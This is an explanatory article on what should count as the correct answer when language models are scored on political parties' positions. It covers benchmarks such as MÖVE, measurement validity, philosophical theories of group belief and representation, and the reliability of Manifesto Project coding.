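# What counts as the correct answer when an AI is scored on a group's views

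## How an AI is scored on a group's views

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting likely continuations, using patterns it learned from very large bodies of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them where political parties stand on issues. Researchers can test whether the replies are accurate by putting a fixed set of questions to the model and comparing its answers with an answer key, the set of answers they treat as correct (machine-learning papers usually call it "ground truth"). The key is harder to settle for a party's views than for arithmetic, because a party publishes a programme, fills in questionnaires, votes in parliament and has members with opinions of their own, and these sources do not always match.

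Voters have the most obvious stake in such tests. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton researchers, reports that between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how a survey words the question. In the Netherlands, the University of Amsterdam (2025) reported that 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 were likely to ask AI for voting advice, against 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. Social scientists also need the scores, because some of them build "silicon samples", in which they describe real people's party and beliefs to a model and it answers a survey in their place. If the model misjudges what a party's supporters think, the error will affect every simulated answer. Anyone building a system to speak for a group, say in a mock negotiation, needs the scores for the same reason.

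### The test from start to finish

The German benchmark MÖVE is a simple example of the whole procedure. The first step is to choose the groups, and *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) used the 64 parties that competed in the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. The questions came from the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application, which is an online questionnaire that compares a user's answers with those of the parties. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education runs it and sets 30 to 40 propositions for each major election, to which the parties reply "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". *MÖVE* used these replies as the correct answers. It dropped every proposition on which a party had given no position, which left 4,788 correct answers.

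The model then receives a prompt containing the party's name, the year, the quoted proposition, and an instruction to classify the party's position with only one of the three replies. The score is accuracy, the share of the model's replies that match the key. The best two of 39 models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini, both reached 0.671.

That number means little without a floor to compare it with. A shorter paper by the same team, *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), supplies one: 47.5% of the answers in the key are "agree", so a program that always replied "agree" would score 0.475 while knowing nothing about German politics. (There is no ceiling to be read off the 0.671, since the flagship models of late 2026 came out after the test.)

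The Wahl-O-Mat gives half credit for near misses instead of requiring an exact match: the same answer scores 1, opposite answers score 0, and "neutral" against either "agree" or "disagree" scores 0.5. In the MÖVE key, 39.7% of answers are "disagree" and 12.8% are "neutral", so a program that always replied "neutral" would score 0.128 by exact matching but 0.564 with half credit. It would then beat a program that always replied "agree", which would score 0.539. Half credit therefore rewards a model for hedging, and a tester who uses it has to compare the model's score with a higher baseline.

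### What the test leaves out

Many studies instead give language models political questionnaires to find out where the models themselves lean. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) used the same Wahl-O-Mat in *GermanPartiesQA*. They gave six commercial models 418 statements from eleven German elections and told them to answer each with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", without mentioning any party. They repeated this ten times, recorded refusals as "neutral", and calculated how closely each model's answers resembled each party's. All six models were closer to the left-wing and green parties than to the right-wing AfD.

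That test has no wrong answers. It compares the model's answers with each party's, and a model whose answers are close to the Greens' may still describe the AfD's programme perfectly. Dalerci and colleagues explicitly distinguish political knowledge from political bias. They chose to study knowledge because results about a model's own leaning change with the wording and language of the prompt.

Some prompts fall in between. Batzner and colleagues also told the models "You are [name]", followed by a real legislator's party, age, gender and education. The model is then answering as a specific person, so one could mark its answers right or wrong. But marking them against the party's official replies assumes that this one politician agrees with the party on everything.

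### Position and salience

An answer key can record two different facts about a group. Its *position* is which side it takes on an issue and how far to that side it is. *Salience* is how much attention the group gives the issue, whichever side it takes. For example, two parties may both talk about immigration constantly but hold opposite positions on it.

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, keep the two apart in a formula. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election, and asked it to recommend a party to each. To judge the advice they needed to know how well each party suited each voter, which they call congruence:

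Congruence with party *j* = −Σ *wᵢ* · |*xᵢ* − *zᵢⱼ*|

Here *xᵢ* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *zᵢⱼ* is the party's position on the same 11-point scale, and *wᵢ* is how important the issue is to the voter, from 1 to 5. A score of zero is a perfect fit. Suppose a voter is at 9 on immigration, with a weight of 5, and at 3 on climate policy, with a weight of 2. A party at 7 on immigration and 6 on climate policy scores −(5×2 + 2×3) = −16. If the voter's two weights were swapped, the same positions would give a score of −19.

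The party positions came from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties on numbered scales. Gemini's recommendation matched the one calculated from these placements for just under 70% of the voters, and it recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as the calculation did. How much of that gap is Gemini's error depends on how accurate the placements are and on the formula used to match voters to parties, since a model could place every party correctly and still weigh the issues differently.

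### Reliability and validity

A measurement is *reliable* to the degree that repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* to the degree that it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

The Princeton audit found both kinds of error. Its 160 participants asked ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off, because its answers vary each time. Two other AI models then rated every answer for partisan slant. Some of the variation was noise, meaning differences between answers to the same question under the same settings. But switching memory on also moved the answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a small shift that repeating the question would not remove.

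Answer keys also contain both systematic and random error. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), still a common reference in political science, notes that methodologists disagree about whether a measure with large random error can be valid. Some call a measure valid if it is correct on average, while others also require its random error to be small. The stricter view seems safer for scoring an AI, because a key often holds only one recorded answer per party and question, so random errors in that answer cannot average out. Errors in the key also limit the score that even a perfectly informed model could reach.

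### From a broad idea to a score

Adcock and Collier's main contribution is a scheme of four levels. The top level is the background concept, the whole range of things people mean by a word such as "democracy". A researcher narrows this to a defined concept (a "systematized concept" in their terms), which has an explicit definition. The researcher then devises an indicator, a systematic procedure for classifying or scoring cases, and applies it to produce the scores. A measurement is valid when one can meaningfully read the scores as statements about the defined concept.

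Adcock and Collier use the example of Mexico before 2000, when one party had held power for decades. Suppose an index gives the country 5 out of 10 for democracy and somebody objects. They might think the index poorly measures democracy as it defines it, which is a complaint about measurement. Or they might think the definition leaves out something that matters, such as social equality, which a better indicator would not fix. Adcock and Collier want the second kind of dispute kept apart from questions of validity, because otherwise the two sides argue past each other.

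The scheme also applies fairly easily to political parties. "What the party stands for" is a background concept, which can be defined as what the party promised voters, the answer its headquarters gives when asked, what informed observers think it wants, what its legislators do, or what its members believe. Each definition needs its own indicator, and therefore its own answer key, so anyone who picks a key also picks a definition, even if they don't mean to.

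*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to an instrument without defining the concept precisely, so nobody can tell exactly what a benchmark measures. It adds that wide use does not make labels valid. MÖVE does better than most because its stated target is the "publicly documented positions" of parties, which is close to a definition. A paper that used the same data to report how well models know "what parties believe" would be claiming much more.

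Wallach and colleagues depart from Adcock and Collier by including disputes about definitions in the discussion of validity, partly so that people affected by a measurement can object to the definition as well as the arithmetic. This has some appeal for a test of how well an AI represents a group, since the group's members presumably have views on what counts as representing them. Keeping the two separate, as Adcock and Collier do, is still useful when two answer keys disagree. At least one key contains an error if both use the same definition, but both may be accurate if their definitions differ, and the disagreement alone does not show which is the case.

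Adcock and Collier note that the accepted meanings of a concept also limit which definitions are plausible at any given time, and for parties there are usually only a few options. Manifestos are the programmes that parties publish for elections, and researchers code them statement by statement. Expert and voter surveys ask people outside the party leadership to place the party on a scale. Questionnaires for voting advice applications let the party answer for itself. Speeches and roll-call votes, in which the legislature records each member's choice, show what the party's politicians say and do. Other surveys ask the party's members and voters for their own views. Communities such as religious or ethnic groups often have no official programme, so a tester has to assemble an answer key from polls, spokespeople or the judgement of members.

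### One party, five keys

An invented example shows how the correct answer can depend on the source used. The test statement is "The government should cap rents in large cities," and the group is a fictional party called the Harbour Party. The party's manifesto does not mention rent caps. Its headquarters answered "agree" on a voting advice questionnaire. Experts placed the party at 5.2 on average, on a scale from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly in favour). Its legislators voted against a bill to introduce a cap. In a survey of its members, 55% disagreed with the statement and 45% agreed.

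A tester now asks an AI whether the Harbour Party agrees, disagrees or is neutral, and counts exact matches.

| Key | What it records | AI replies "agree" | AI replies "neutral" | AI replies "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto | Nothing | No score | No score | No score |
| Questionnaire | Agree | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Experts | 5.2 out of 10, read as neutral | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
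| Legislators' votes | Against | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Members | 55% disagree | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Every reply is right under some key and wrong under others, even though the AI stays the same. The blank row reflects a decision to drop the question. If the tester counted silence as neutrality instead, "neutral" would be correct there. In the last row, an AI that replies "disagree" gets full marks without showing that it knows about the other 45%.

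All five records could be accurate. The legislators may have voted against the bill because it also raised property taxes. A party official who said so would be objecting to the measurement, since the vote would be a poor indicator of where the legislators stand on rent caps. A member who said that the party "really" opposes caps, because most members do, would be arguing about the definition of a party's view. Theories of group belief differ on whether a group can hold a view that most of its members reject.

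Whether an answer is correct also depends on the wording of the prompt. MÖVE asks the AI how a party positioned itself on a statement in a given year, without mentioning the Wahl-O-Mat. If an AI replied "disagree" to a prompt like that because it knew how the Harbour Party's legislators had voted, its answer would be defensible but would lose the point. The same answer would be wrong if the prompt had been about the party's answer to the questionnaire.

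## What makes a view the group's own

In the invented Harbour Party, most members opposed rent caps, but headquarters had answered in favour of them. Whether headquarters was wrong about the party depends on what it takes for a group to hold a view. Philosophers disagree about that, and each of their theories supports a different answer key.

### Adding up the members

The simplest theory, which philosophers call a summative account, is that a group's view is the sum of its members' views. Anthony Quinton defended it in the 1970s, in a passage that Pettit (2003) quotes and rejects in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. Quinton held that talking about a group's beliefs is only a roundabout way of talking about its members' beliefs. In the simple version given in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups* (Gilbert and Pilchman, 2014), a group believes something if and only if all or most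 of its members believe it. A stricter version also requires everyone in the group to know that most members believe it.

On this theory, the right answer key is a survey of the group's members, and a manifesto is at best indirect evidence of what the survey would find. But it is unclear whose answers should count. L. Jonathan Cohen, who held a similar view, allowed for a majority of either members or "official representatives". For a party, this means two different surveys, and members' and leaders' answers can differ measurably.

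The summative account has the advantage of needing no group mind. Its critics reply with cases in which people ascribe a view to a group although none of its members may hold it. In Gilbert and Pilchman's example, Joe says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and Karen agrees out of politeness. When a third person grumbles about the weather, Karen answers that "we" think it's a lovely day. She seems to be right, whatever she and Joe privately think. A defender of the account can answer that this is loose talk, and Quinton called such talk metaphorical. The example shows how people use "we think", but it doesn't show that a survey of members would be the wrong answer key.

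Pettit has a different objection. If a group belief is just a majority opinion among the members, then every subset of members with a majority opinion has a group belief too. The party's left-handed members would have a view on rent caps in the same sense that the party does.

### Committing as a body

Margaret Gilbert proposed the main rival in *Modelling collective belief* (1987) and has developed it since. On her account, the members of a group collectively believe something if and only if they are jointly committed to believe it as a body.

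Gilbert (2015) explains in *Joint Commitment* that a joint commitment normally arises when each person openly expresses readiness to commit them all, and all of them know that everyone has done so. After that, nobody can withdraw alone, as they could from a personal decision by changing their mind. Members believe something "as a body" when they act and speak so that together they imitate a single believer. A member may still say "Personally, I doubt it", but may not simply deny the group's view when speaking as one of the group.

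Unlike the summative account, Gilbert's explains why a legislator who contradicts the party line on television can expect a rebuke, perhaps from colleagues who privately agree. Members have no duty to voice an opinion just because most of them hold it. On Gilbert's account, a joint commitment does create such a duty, which each member owes to the others. The correct answer is therefore whatever the party has openly adopted, such as a programme passed at its congress. If a survey found that members privately disagreed with that programme, this would not show that the programme misstates the party's view.

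Some philosophers accept that Gilbert has described something real but deny that it is belief. They call it acceptance, which people can choose for practical reasons, whereas belief is involuntary and aims at truth. Gilbert and Pilchman answer with the example of six strangers on a train who all agree that the carriage is stuffy. They argue that whoever accepts a view must will it, and the six were not yet a group when they spoke, so no group could have willed the view. The dispute probably matters little for an answer key. A party may well choose its position on rent caps for electoral reasons, but a tester can record that position whether it is called belief or acceptance.

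### Three members and three claims

Suppose a party has three members, who vote on three proposals: spend more on defence (P), take on no new debt (Q) and raise taxes (R). All three members agree that no other spending can be cut, so P and Q together require R.

| | P: more for defence | Q: no new debt | R: raise taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
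| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent. Member 2 would borrow the money, and Member 3 would not spend it. Yet the majorities together demand more spending without borrowing or taxes to pay for it. Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002), they trace it to legal scholars, who had noticed that a court can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether its judges vote on the verdict itself or on the points of law and fact behind it.

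A tester who built an answer key from these majorities would record "agree", "agree" and "disagree". Those answers contradict each other, so a consistent spokesperson could score at most two out of three, which is also what each member would score. An AI could get full marks only by describing a programme that no government could carry out, and a tester who put each claim in a separate prompt might never notice the contradiction.

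The votes can happen on different days. In Pettit's example, a party decides by majority in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on spending in other areas, and a majority may want to increase that too, even though every member has been consistent. Pettit thinks a party that let all three decisions stand would become "a laughing-stock".

Majority voting is not the only procedure with this problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure for combining judgments can meet all of the following conditions:

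- it works for every possible combination of consistent individual views;
- it gives every member equal weight;
- it treats every proposition alike, so that the group's judgment on each depends only on the pattern of members' judgments on that proposition;
- its results are always complete (the group takes a side on everything), consistent, and closed under deduction (the group accepts whatever follows from its views).

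A tester could, for instance, give up completeness by recording a position only when a large enough majority holds it. With *k* propositions, a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. If more than two thirds of the members back each of three claims, at least one member must back all three, and since that member's views are consistent, so are the claims. In the example no majority is larger than two thirds, so the answer key would be blank. For a questionnaire of 30 propositions the threshold is 29/30, or nearly 97%, which few parties would reach on anything controversial.

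Majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of members can be arranged from left to right so that, on every proposition, those in favour are all on one side of those against. The results are then the views of the member in the middle. The three members above cannot be arranged this way. How often real parties are like them is an empirical question, and the theorem shows only that majority voting on each item does not rule out inconsistency.

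### Groups that make up their own minds

List and Pettit think that organised groups can escape the dilemma by giving up some responsiveness to their members. A group can vote on the premises and derive its conclusion from the results. The party above would then raise taxes, although two of its three members are against it. In another example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each premise (the danger is serious, the measure would work, the loss is bearable) has a majority, but all three reject the conclusion because each doubts a different premise. If the group follows its votes on the premises, it adopts a view that no member holds.

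Alternatively, the group can check each new vote against its earlier ones and, where they clash, discuss which to drop. Pettit argues that any group with a purpose must do something like this, because it cannot pursue that purpose by acting on contradictory judgments. He regards a group that does this as an agent with its own beliefs and intentions, and he counts political parties among such groups.

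Pettit (2023) argues in *Five elements of group agency* that when an authorised spokesperson states a group's view, the statement makes that view the group's rather than reporting one that already existed. This is because the members have agreed, at least tacitly, to act on what the spokesperson says. So a party's official answer to a questionnaire could not be mistaken about the party's position in the way that an outside expert's estimate could. On this theory, the best answer key is what the party's own decision procedure produced, whether that is an adopted programme or a reply from an office with authority to give one. This assumes that the party then acts accordingly. Pettit defines an agent by what it reliably does as well as by what it endorses, so a position that never affected the party's conduct might not count as the party's own.

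### When the official view is a lie

Jennifer Lackey thinks that theories like these make it too easy for a group to believe whatever suits it. In *Group belief*, an essay for Oxford University Press's blog, she describes a slightly fictionalised Philip Morris. Every director of the tobacco company believes the evidence that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. Because of the money at stake, they jointly accept as the company's official position that smoking is neither very addictive nor harmful, and they advertise accordingly. We would naturally say that the company is lying, but if joint acceptance is enough for group belief, the company believes its advertisements and so cannot be lying.

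She also has a version aimed at voting on premises. Three directors agree that smoking is safe only if it causes none of three diseases, but each thinks it causes a different one, so all three think it unsafe. Yet for each disease a majority denies the link, so voting on premises yields the belief that smoking is safe.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, agrees that this procedure can go wrong, but for a different reason, which is that yes-or-no votes don't show how sure people are. A committee that is 97% sure of each of three independent premises should be only about 91% sure of the conclusion that all three are true. If the stakes are high enough that it should be 95% sure before believing something, it should not believe the conclusion even though it believes every premise.

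In Lackey's own theory, a group believes something if a significant percentage of its "operative" members believe it and their grounds, taken together, are not substantively incoherent. For a party, the operative members would presumably be the people who run it. The ideal answer key would then be a confidential survey of their beliefs and reasons.

The requirement about reasons looks too strict for politics. Half of a party might oppose a trade deal because it restricts business too much, and the other half because it restricts business too little. On Lackey's account, the party may then not believe that the deal is bad, even though the party campaigns and votes against it. Pettigrew makes a similar objection, using the example of a scientific community whose members all accept a theory, but for contradictory reasons. The community hires, teaches and funds research as if the theory were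 true, and the obvious explanation is that the community believes it.

Philosophers also dispute whether the lying company defeats Gilbert's account. In *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, Schwengerer (2022) argues that Lackey's cases are not decisive. In an online discussion at the 94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society in 2020, Bill Wringe suggested amending the account so that joint acceptance counts as belief unless the group's other behaviour makes sense only if it believes the opposite. Under this amendment, joint acceptance by a tobacco company that pays for research to obscure the evidence would not count as belief. Lackey replied that a really good liar behaves exactly as a believer would.

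Her objection is stronger for factual claims like "smoking is safe" than for the policy statements that make up most political questionnaires. A party that promises rent caps and then introduces them favours rent caps, even if its leaders privately think them a mistake. A promise that the leaders never intend to keep is a harder case, because an answer key based on the manifesto would record the promise correctly but mislead anyone who read it as a record of intentions. The German MÖVE benchmark avoids this problem by asking only about publicly documented positions.

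Pettigrew concludes that there is no single correct account of group belief, which seems right for testers. A voter who wants to know what a party has promised needs a different answer key from a historian studying what its leaders thought.

### Standing for people and acting for them

An AI can describe a group, but it can also take the group's place, in which case the tester needs to know what representing people involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* quotes the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who defined representing as to "make present again". Pitkin distinguished two broad ways of doing this. A representative can *stand for* people, by resembling them or by serving as their symbol, as a flag does for a country, or *act for* them, as a lawyer does for a client.

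Standing for a group and acting for it call for different answer keys. Social scientists use "silicon samples", in which a model answers surveys in place of real people, to stand for a population. If 55% of a party's members oppose rent caps, about 55% of the model's answers should oppose them too. An AI that negotiates on the party's behalf is acting for it, and would be useless if it took the minority's side in 45% of meetings. It needs instructions from someone entitled to give them, and some judgement about what to concede.

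Acting for people may even mean departing from their opinions. *The Concept of Representation* (Pitkin, 1967) describes how the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke held that representatives represent interests, which he thought existed objectively, apart from anyone's wishes. If Burke was right, a representative could serve people well while contradicting every survey of them, and no record of their opinions could be the answer key.

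Most current tests require an AI only to portray a group accurately, which is simpler than resembling its members or having authority to speak for them. Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, points out that German has separate verbs for acting on someone's behalf (*vertreten*) and portraying something (*darstellen*). He finds "standing for" a poor label for portrayal, because a portrait always shows its subject *as* something. An AI that tells a voter "the party agrees" is portraying the party as agreeing, and it can do that accurately without the resemblance or the authority.

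### Two hard cases

The theories come apart most clearly when a leader has written the manifesto alone, or when the members have never considered the question.

| Theory | Best key | Leader wrote the manifesto alone | Members never considered the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summative | Survey of members | The party's view only if most members agree | No view |
| Gilbert | Positions openly adopted | The party's view if members have committed to follow the leader | No view, unless someone they authorised has answered |
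| List and Pettit | Results of the party's decision procedure | The party's view if the procedure gives the leader that power | A view, if earlier commitments settle it |
| Lackey | Confidential survey of those who run the party | The party's view if enough of them sincerely agree, on compatible grounds | No view, unless enough of those who run it have one |

Gilbert and Pilchman allow that members can be jointly committed to believe whatever their leader says in a given setting. If the leader declares that eating meat is wrong, that becomes the collective belief, and members may be bound by it without knowing it. A member who had not heard the declaration could therefore tell a pollster the opposite, and the poll would accurately record the member's own view while the declaration accurately recorded the group's.

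Pettit is more hesitant about one-person rule. He says a body under a single dictator might really be one individual with many helpers, in which case the manifesto would record only the leader's views. List and Pettit add that a leader's authority is usually subject to appeal and reversal. A tester could therefore check whether the party's rules let the leader write the manifesto, and whether anyone with the power to object did so after it came out.

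If a survey asks a question that no member of the group has considered, members will still answer, but they may form their opinions on the spot. Shokri proposes that a group believes something if a sufficient majority of members believe it *given considerations that belong to the group*, and also believe that most of the others do. On this account, a pollster would have to change the wording to "Given what this party stands for, should it support rent caps?" and follow up with a question about the other members. Someone with no personal opinion on rents might then give a considered answer.

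On Pettit's theory, a party can also have views that its authorised spokespeople have never voiced. He argues that treating a group as an agent means attributing to it the beliefs that make sense of the ones it has stated. If the party with three members had adopted P and Q and never discussed R, an AI that answered "agree" to raising taxes would be drawing the conclusion that the party's commitments require. A tester who dropped the item because the manifesto doesn't mention it would be excluding a fair question. The inference is still risky, because a party that notices what its commitments imply can abandon one of them instead of accepting the conclusion. Two of the three members in the example would rather do that than raise taxes.

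## Election manifestos

The theories of Gilbert and of List and Pettit both favour an answer key of positions that a party has formally adopted, and an election manifesto is usually the longest list of these. In many parties the leadership or a committee writes a draft, which a convention amends, sometimes extensively, and then votes on. *The Manifesto Corpus* (Merz, Regel and Lewandowski, 2016) compares the drafts of two German programmes from 2013 with the final versions. The Greens' convention added almost half of the statements in its final programme, and the Social Democrats' convention added 15%. A tester needs the adopted text, because the draft contains only what the leadership or committee proposed.

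A manifesto is also public and dated, so anyone can check what the party promised before a particular election. Dinas and Gemenis (2010), in *Measuring Parties’ Ideological Positions with Manifesto Data*, add that manifestos are more impartial than expert surveys or opinion polls, which record how analysts or voters perceive a party. Most researchers who want manifestos in bulk get them from the Manifesto Project, which was founded in 1979 and covers 67 countries, with texts going back to 1945.

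Budge also has a theory of why counting a manifesto's statements should reveal what the party wants. As summarised in *Noughts and Crosses* (Hans and Hönnige 2008), parties seldom argue for and against the same proposal, because most issues have only one position that a party can viably defend in public. No party campaigns for more crime, for example. Each party therefore talks at length about the issues that suit it and ignores the rest, so the space it gives to an issue shows where it stands. Michael Laver, another political scientist, objects that how much a party emphasises an issue is independent of its position on it, as seems to be the case with immigration.

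### From text to a left–right score

The Project hires coders, usually political scientists who are native speakers of the manifesto's language. They first split the text into "quasi-sentences", each containing exactly one statement. "We will cut taxes for small firms and hire more police" would become two quasi-sentences. The coders then give each quasi-sentence one of 56 categories, such as "Incentives" for the tax cut and "Law and Order" for the police, and the Project publishes the percentage of the manifesto in each category. Some categories come in opposed pairs (favourable and unfavourable mentions of the military, for example), while others, such as environmental protection, have no opposite.

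These percentages do not show whether a party agrees with a specific proposal such as a rent cap. To find that out, someone has to read the text. Researchers mostly use the percentages to place parties on a left–right scale. The standard index counts 13 categories as right-wing, including free markets and law and order, and 13 as left-wing, including market regulation and welfare expansion. If *R* and *L* are the numbers of right-wing and left-wing statements and *N* is the total number of statements, then:

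Standard index = 100 × (*R* − *L*) / *N*

Suppose 200 of a manifesto's 1,000 statements are right-wing and 100 are left-wing. Its index is 20 − 10 = +10. If the party then adds 700 statements on neutral subjects such as technology, the index falls to 5.9. The party seems to have moved towards the centre, although it has not withdrawn or changed any of its promises.

Benoit, Laver and colleagues (2012), in *How to scale coded text units without bias*, recommend a logarithmic scale that leaves out the neutral statements:

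Log ratio = ln((*R* + 0.5) / (*L* + 0.5))

Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the formula defined when a manifesto has no statements on one side. The example scores 0.69 with or without the extra 700 statements. A simpler way to ignore neutral text is to divide *R* − *L* by *R* + *L*, but Benoit and colleagues reject it because a manifesto with no left-wing statements then gets the maximum score whether it has one right-wing statement or a hundred.

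| Right | Left | Neutral | Standard index | (*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*) | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 700 | +10 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 100 | 1,400 | +5.9 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 99 | +1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | +100 | 1 | 5.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | +10 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The better formula depends on what the answer key is supposed to record. On Budge's theory, the 700 extra statements are informative because the party now gives a smaller share of its attention to right-wing themes. If the key is meant to record which side the party takes when it takes one, the extra statements are irrelevant and the log ratio fits better.

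The manifesto in the last row of the table has only ten statements, yet its standard index is the same as that of the thousand-statement manifesto in the first row. Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov (2009), in *Treating words as data with error*, complained that users of the Project's data had never had any measure of the uncertainty around each estimate. They proposed bootstrapping, in which a computer draws statements at random from the manifesto, with repeats allowed, until it has a new manifesto of the same length, and then recalculates the index. Repeating this many times shows how much the index varies. For the thousand-statement example, about 95% of the results would lie between 7 and 13. With the same proportions but only 65 statements, which Hans and Hönnige give as the average length of a Japanese manifesto up to 2003, the range would be from −3 to 23, so the party might not be on the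 right at all. Even these ranges are optimistic, because bootstrapping assumes that the coders chose the right categories.

### How often coders agree

Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit tested the coders in an experiment published in 2012. Coders categorised two short instructional texts, one from a British manifesto and one from New Zealand, and the researchers compared the results with a master version. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (Li and Fang, 2026) reports a median kappa of 0.43 for the British text and 0.54 for the New Zealand one. Researchers who annotate texts commonly want at least 0.67. Li and Fang also calculated simple agreement from the released data. On average, 17 coders matched the master on 47% of the 107 British statements, and 12 coders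 matched it on 60% of the 72 from New Zealand.

The Project's staff do not dispute this. Merz and colleagues put agreement with a master copy at "only around 0.5" for individual codes, but reply that some of the error cancels out in the totals. If a coder wrongly moves five statements out of a category and five others into it, the category's percentage is still correct. They illustrate this with a computer program instead of a human coder. They trained the program on older German manifestos and had it code the five main parties' manifestos from 2013. It chose the same category as the human coder for only 42% of statements, but its category totals correlated with the human totals at 0.88.

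The Project's published reliability figures can look reassuring because they compare totals rather than individual codes. According to *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides on Benoit's website, the reliability figure in the dataset is the correlation between a coder's category percentages and those of the master version, so it misses errors that cancel out in the totals.

However, only random errors cancel out. According to Benoit and colleagues, coders tend to overuse a category called "Political Authority". Because that category counts as right-wing, this pushes the index to the right however long the manifesto is. Confusing two left-wing categories with each other doesn't affect the index. An answer key based on totals is therefore safer than one based on the codes of single sentences, but it isn't free of bias.

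McDonald and Budge defend the data more generally in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*. They argue that the estimates have proved robust and valid in a wide variety of research, and that of two existing assessments of their random error, one strongly overstates their reliability and the other understates it. This defence is reasonable for studies that compare hundreds of parties, where errors in individual scores matter less, but weaker for a tester who marks an AI against single entries.

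Outsiders can now check the coding more easily. Before 2009, coders wrote in the margins of printed manifestos and reported only the totals, so nobody else could see how they had classified a sentence. The Project now links each code to its text, keeps old versions of the data, and has revised its coding instructions several times (the fifth version came out in 2021). Li and Fang found 590 cases in recent manifestos where a sentence was repeated within the same manifesto, and in 161 of them the copies had different codes. Context could justify some of these differences, since the same sentence can have different meanings in chapters on schools and tax.

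Merz and colleagues describe how Alexander Horn and Kees van Kersbergen used the linked texts to reread the statements in German manifestos that coders had filed as favourable to equality. Parties of the traditional left mostly meant economic inequality, while right-wing parties tended to mean discrimination and inclusion. Two parties can therefore have the same percentage in this category but want different things, and more careful coding under the same scheme would not reveal the difference. One solution is to recode the texts for a specific question, which need not be expensive. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) got results comparable to experts' by distributing political texts to large numbers of non-experts.

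### Communists level with conservatives

The standard index can badly misplace a party, as it did in Greece. Dinas and Gemenis examined Greek parties from 1974 to 2000 and found that the index put the Communist Party, one of the most radical in Western Europe, level with the conservative New Democracy in 1985 and 1996. Budge and his colleague Hans-Dieter Klingemann had attributed the convergence to a coalition that the two parties formed in 1989. Dinas and Gemenis reply that the same index put the parties furthest apart in 1989. The coalition lasted only a few months, and its purpose was to let prosecutors pursue Socialist ministers over financial scandals.

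Kostas Gemenis later identified a more likely cause. Some of the Greek texts were not manifestos. When a party has published no programme, or the Project cannot find it, coders work from a stand-in such as a leader's speech or a newspaper report. Merz and colleagues say this happens in a "few cases", while Gemenis counted a significant number. According to Benoit and colleagues' reply to him, Gemenis found two problems with the stand-ins. Coders filed many statements in left-wing Greek leaders' speeches under political authority and social harmony, which both count as right-wing. Stand-ins also contain more text that fits no category, which pulls the standard index towards zero, as the 700 neutral statements did.

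Gemenis concluded that the only remedy was to find and code the real manifestos. Benoit and colleagues agree with his diagnosis but think a better scale would remove much of the error in the meantime. They recommend a log-ratio scale that uses only economic categories, which excludes authority and harmony. On that scale, the main Greek parties of 1996 fell in the same order as in expert surveys, but the margin of error for Synaspismos, a smaller left-wing party, was too wide to distinguish it from either the Socialists or the conservatives.

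This works for a researcher who needs a rough economic position for every party. But no formula can recover a promise that the leader left out of a speech, so a tester asking about particular policies would do better to drop the documents that stand in for manifestos. That is fairly easy for recent texts, because the Project's corpus records each document's type.

The Greek case also showed how much a party's estimated position depends on the method used to calculate it from the codes. Dinas and Gemenis applied six published methods to the same codes. They estimated reliability from how closely each party's scores at successive elections were related. The standard index had a reliability of 0.59 and 0.65 in two versions of the calculation, and the best two methods had 0.71 and 0.73. (One of those two averages each score with the party's scores at neighbouring elections, which makes the scores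 look steadier.) Hans and Hönnige found a similar problem in the United States, where one well-known scale put the Democrats to the right of the Republicans at some elections after 1945. Dinas and Gemenis advise researchers to try several methods and check the results against other sources.

They also mention that a perfectly coded manifesto could still mislead, because a party that everyone knows to be extreme can publish a moderate programme when its reputation already sets it apart. An AI that called such a party extreme would lose points if the answer key were based on manifestos, although it might be right about what the party wants.

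### Silent, vague, joint and missing programmes

Most manifestos omit many of the topics the Project looks for. Hans and Hönnige examined 3,305 cases from 49 countries between 1945 and 2003 and found that 53.5% of category entries were zero, or about 30 of the 56 categories per manifesto. Under Budge's theory, these zeros are meaningful because a party keeps quiet about policies it opposes. Hans and Hönnige think many of them mean nothing. They compare a zero to a survey answer that could stand for "no", a refusal to reply, or a question nobody asked.

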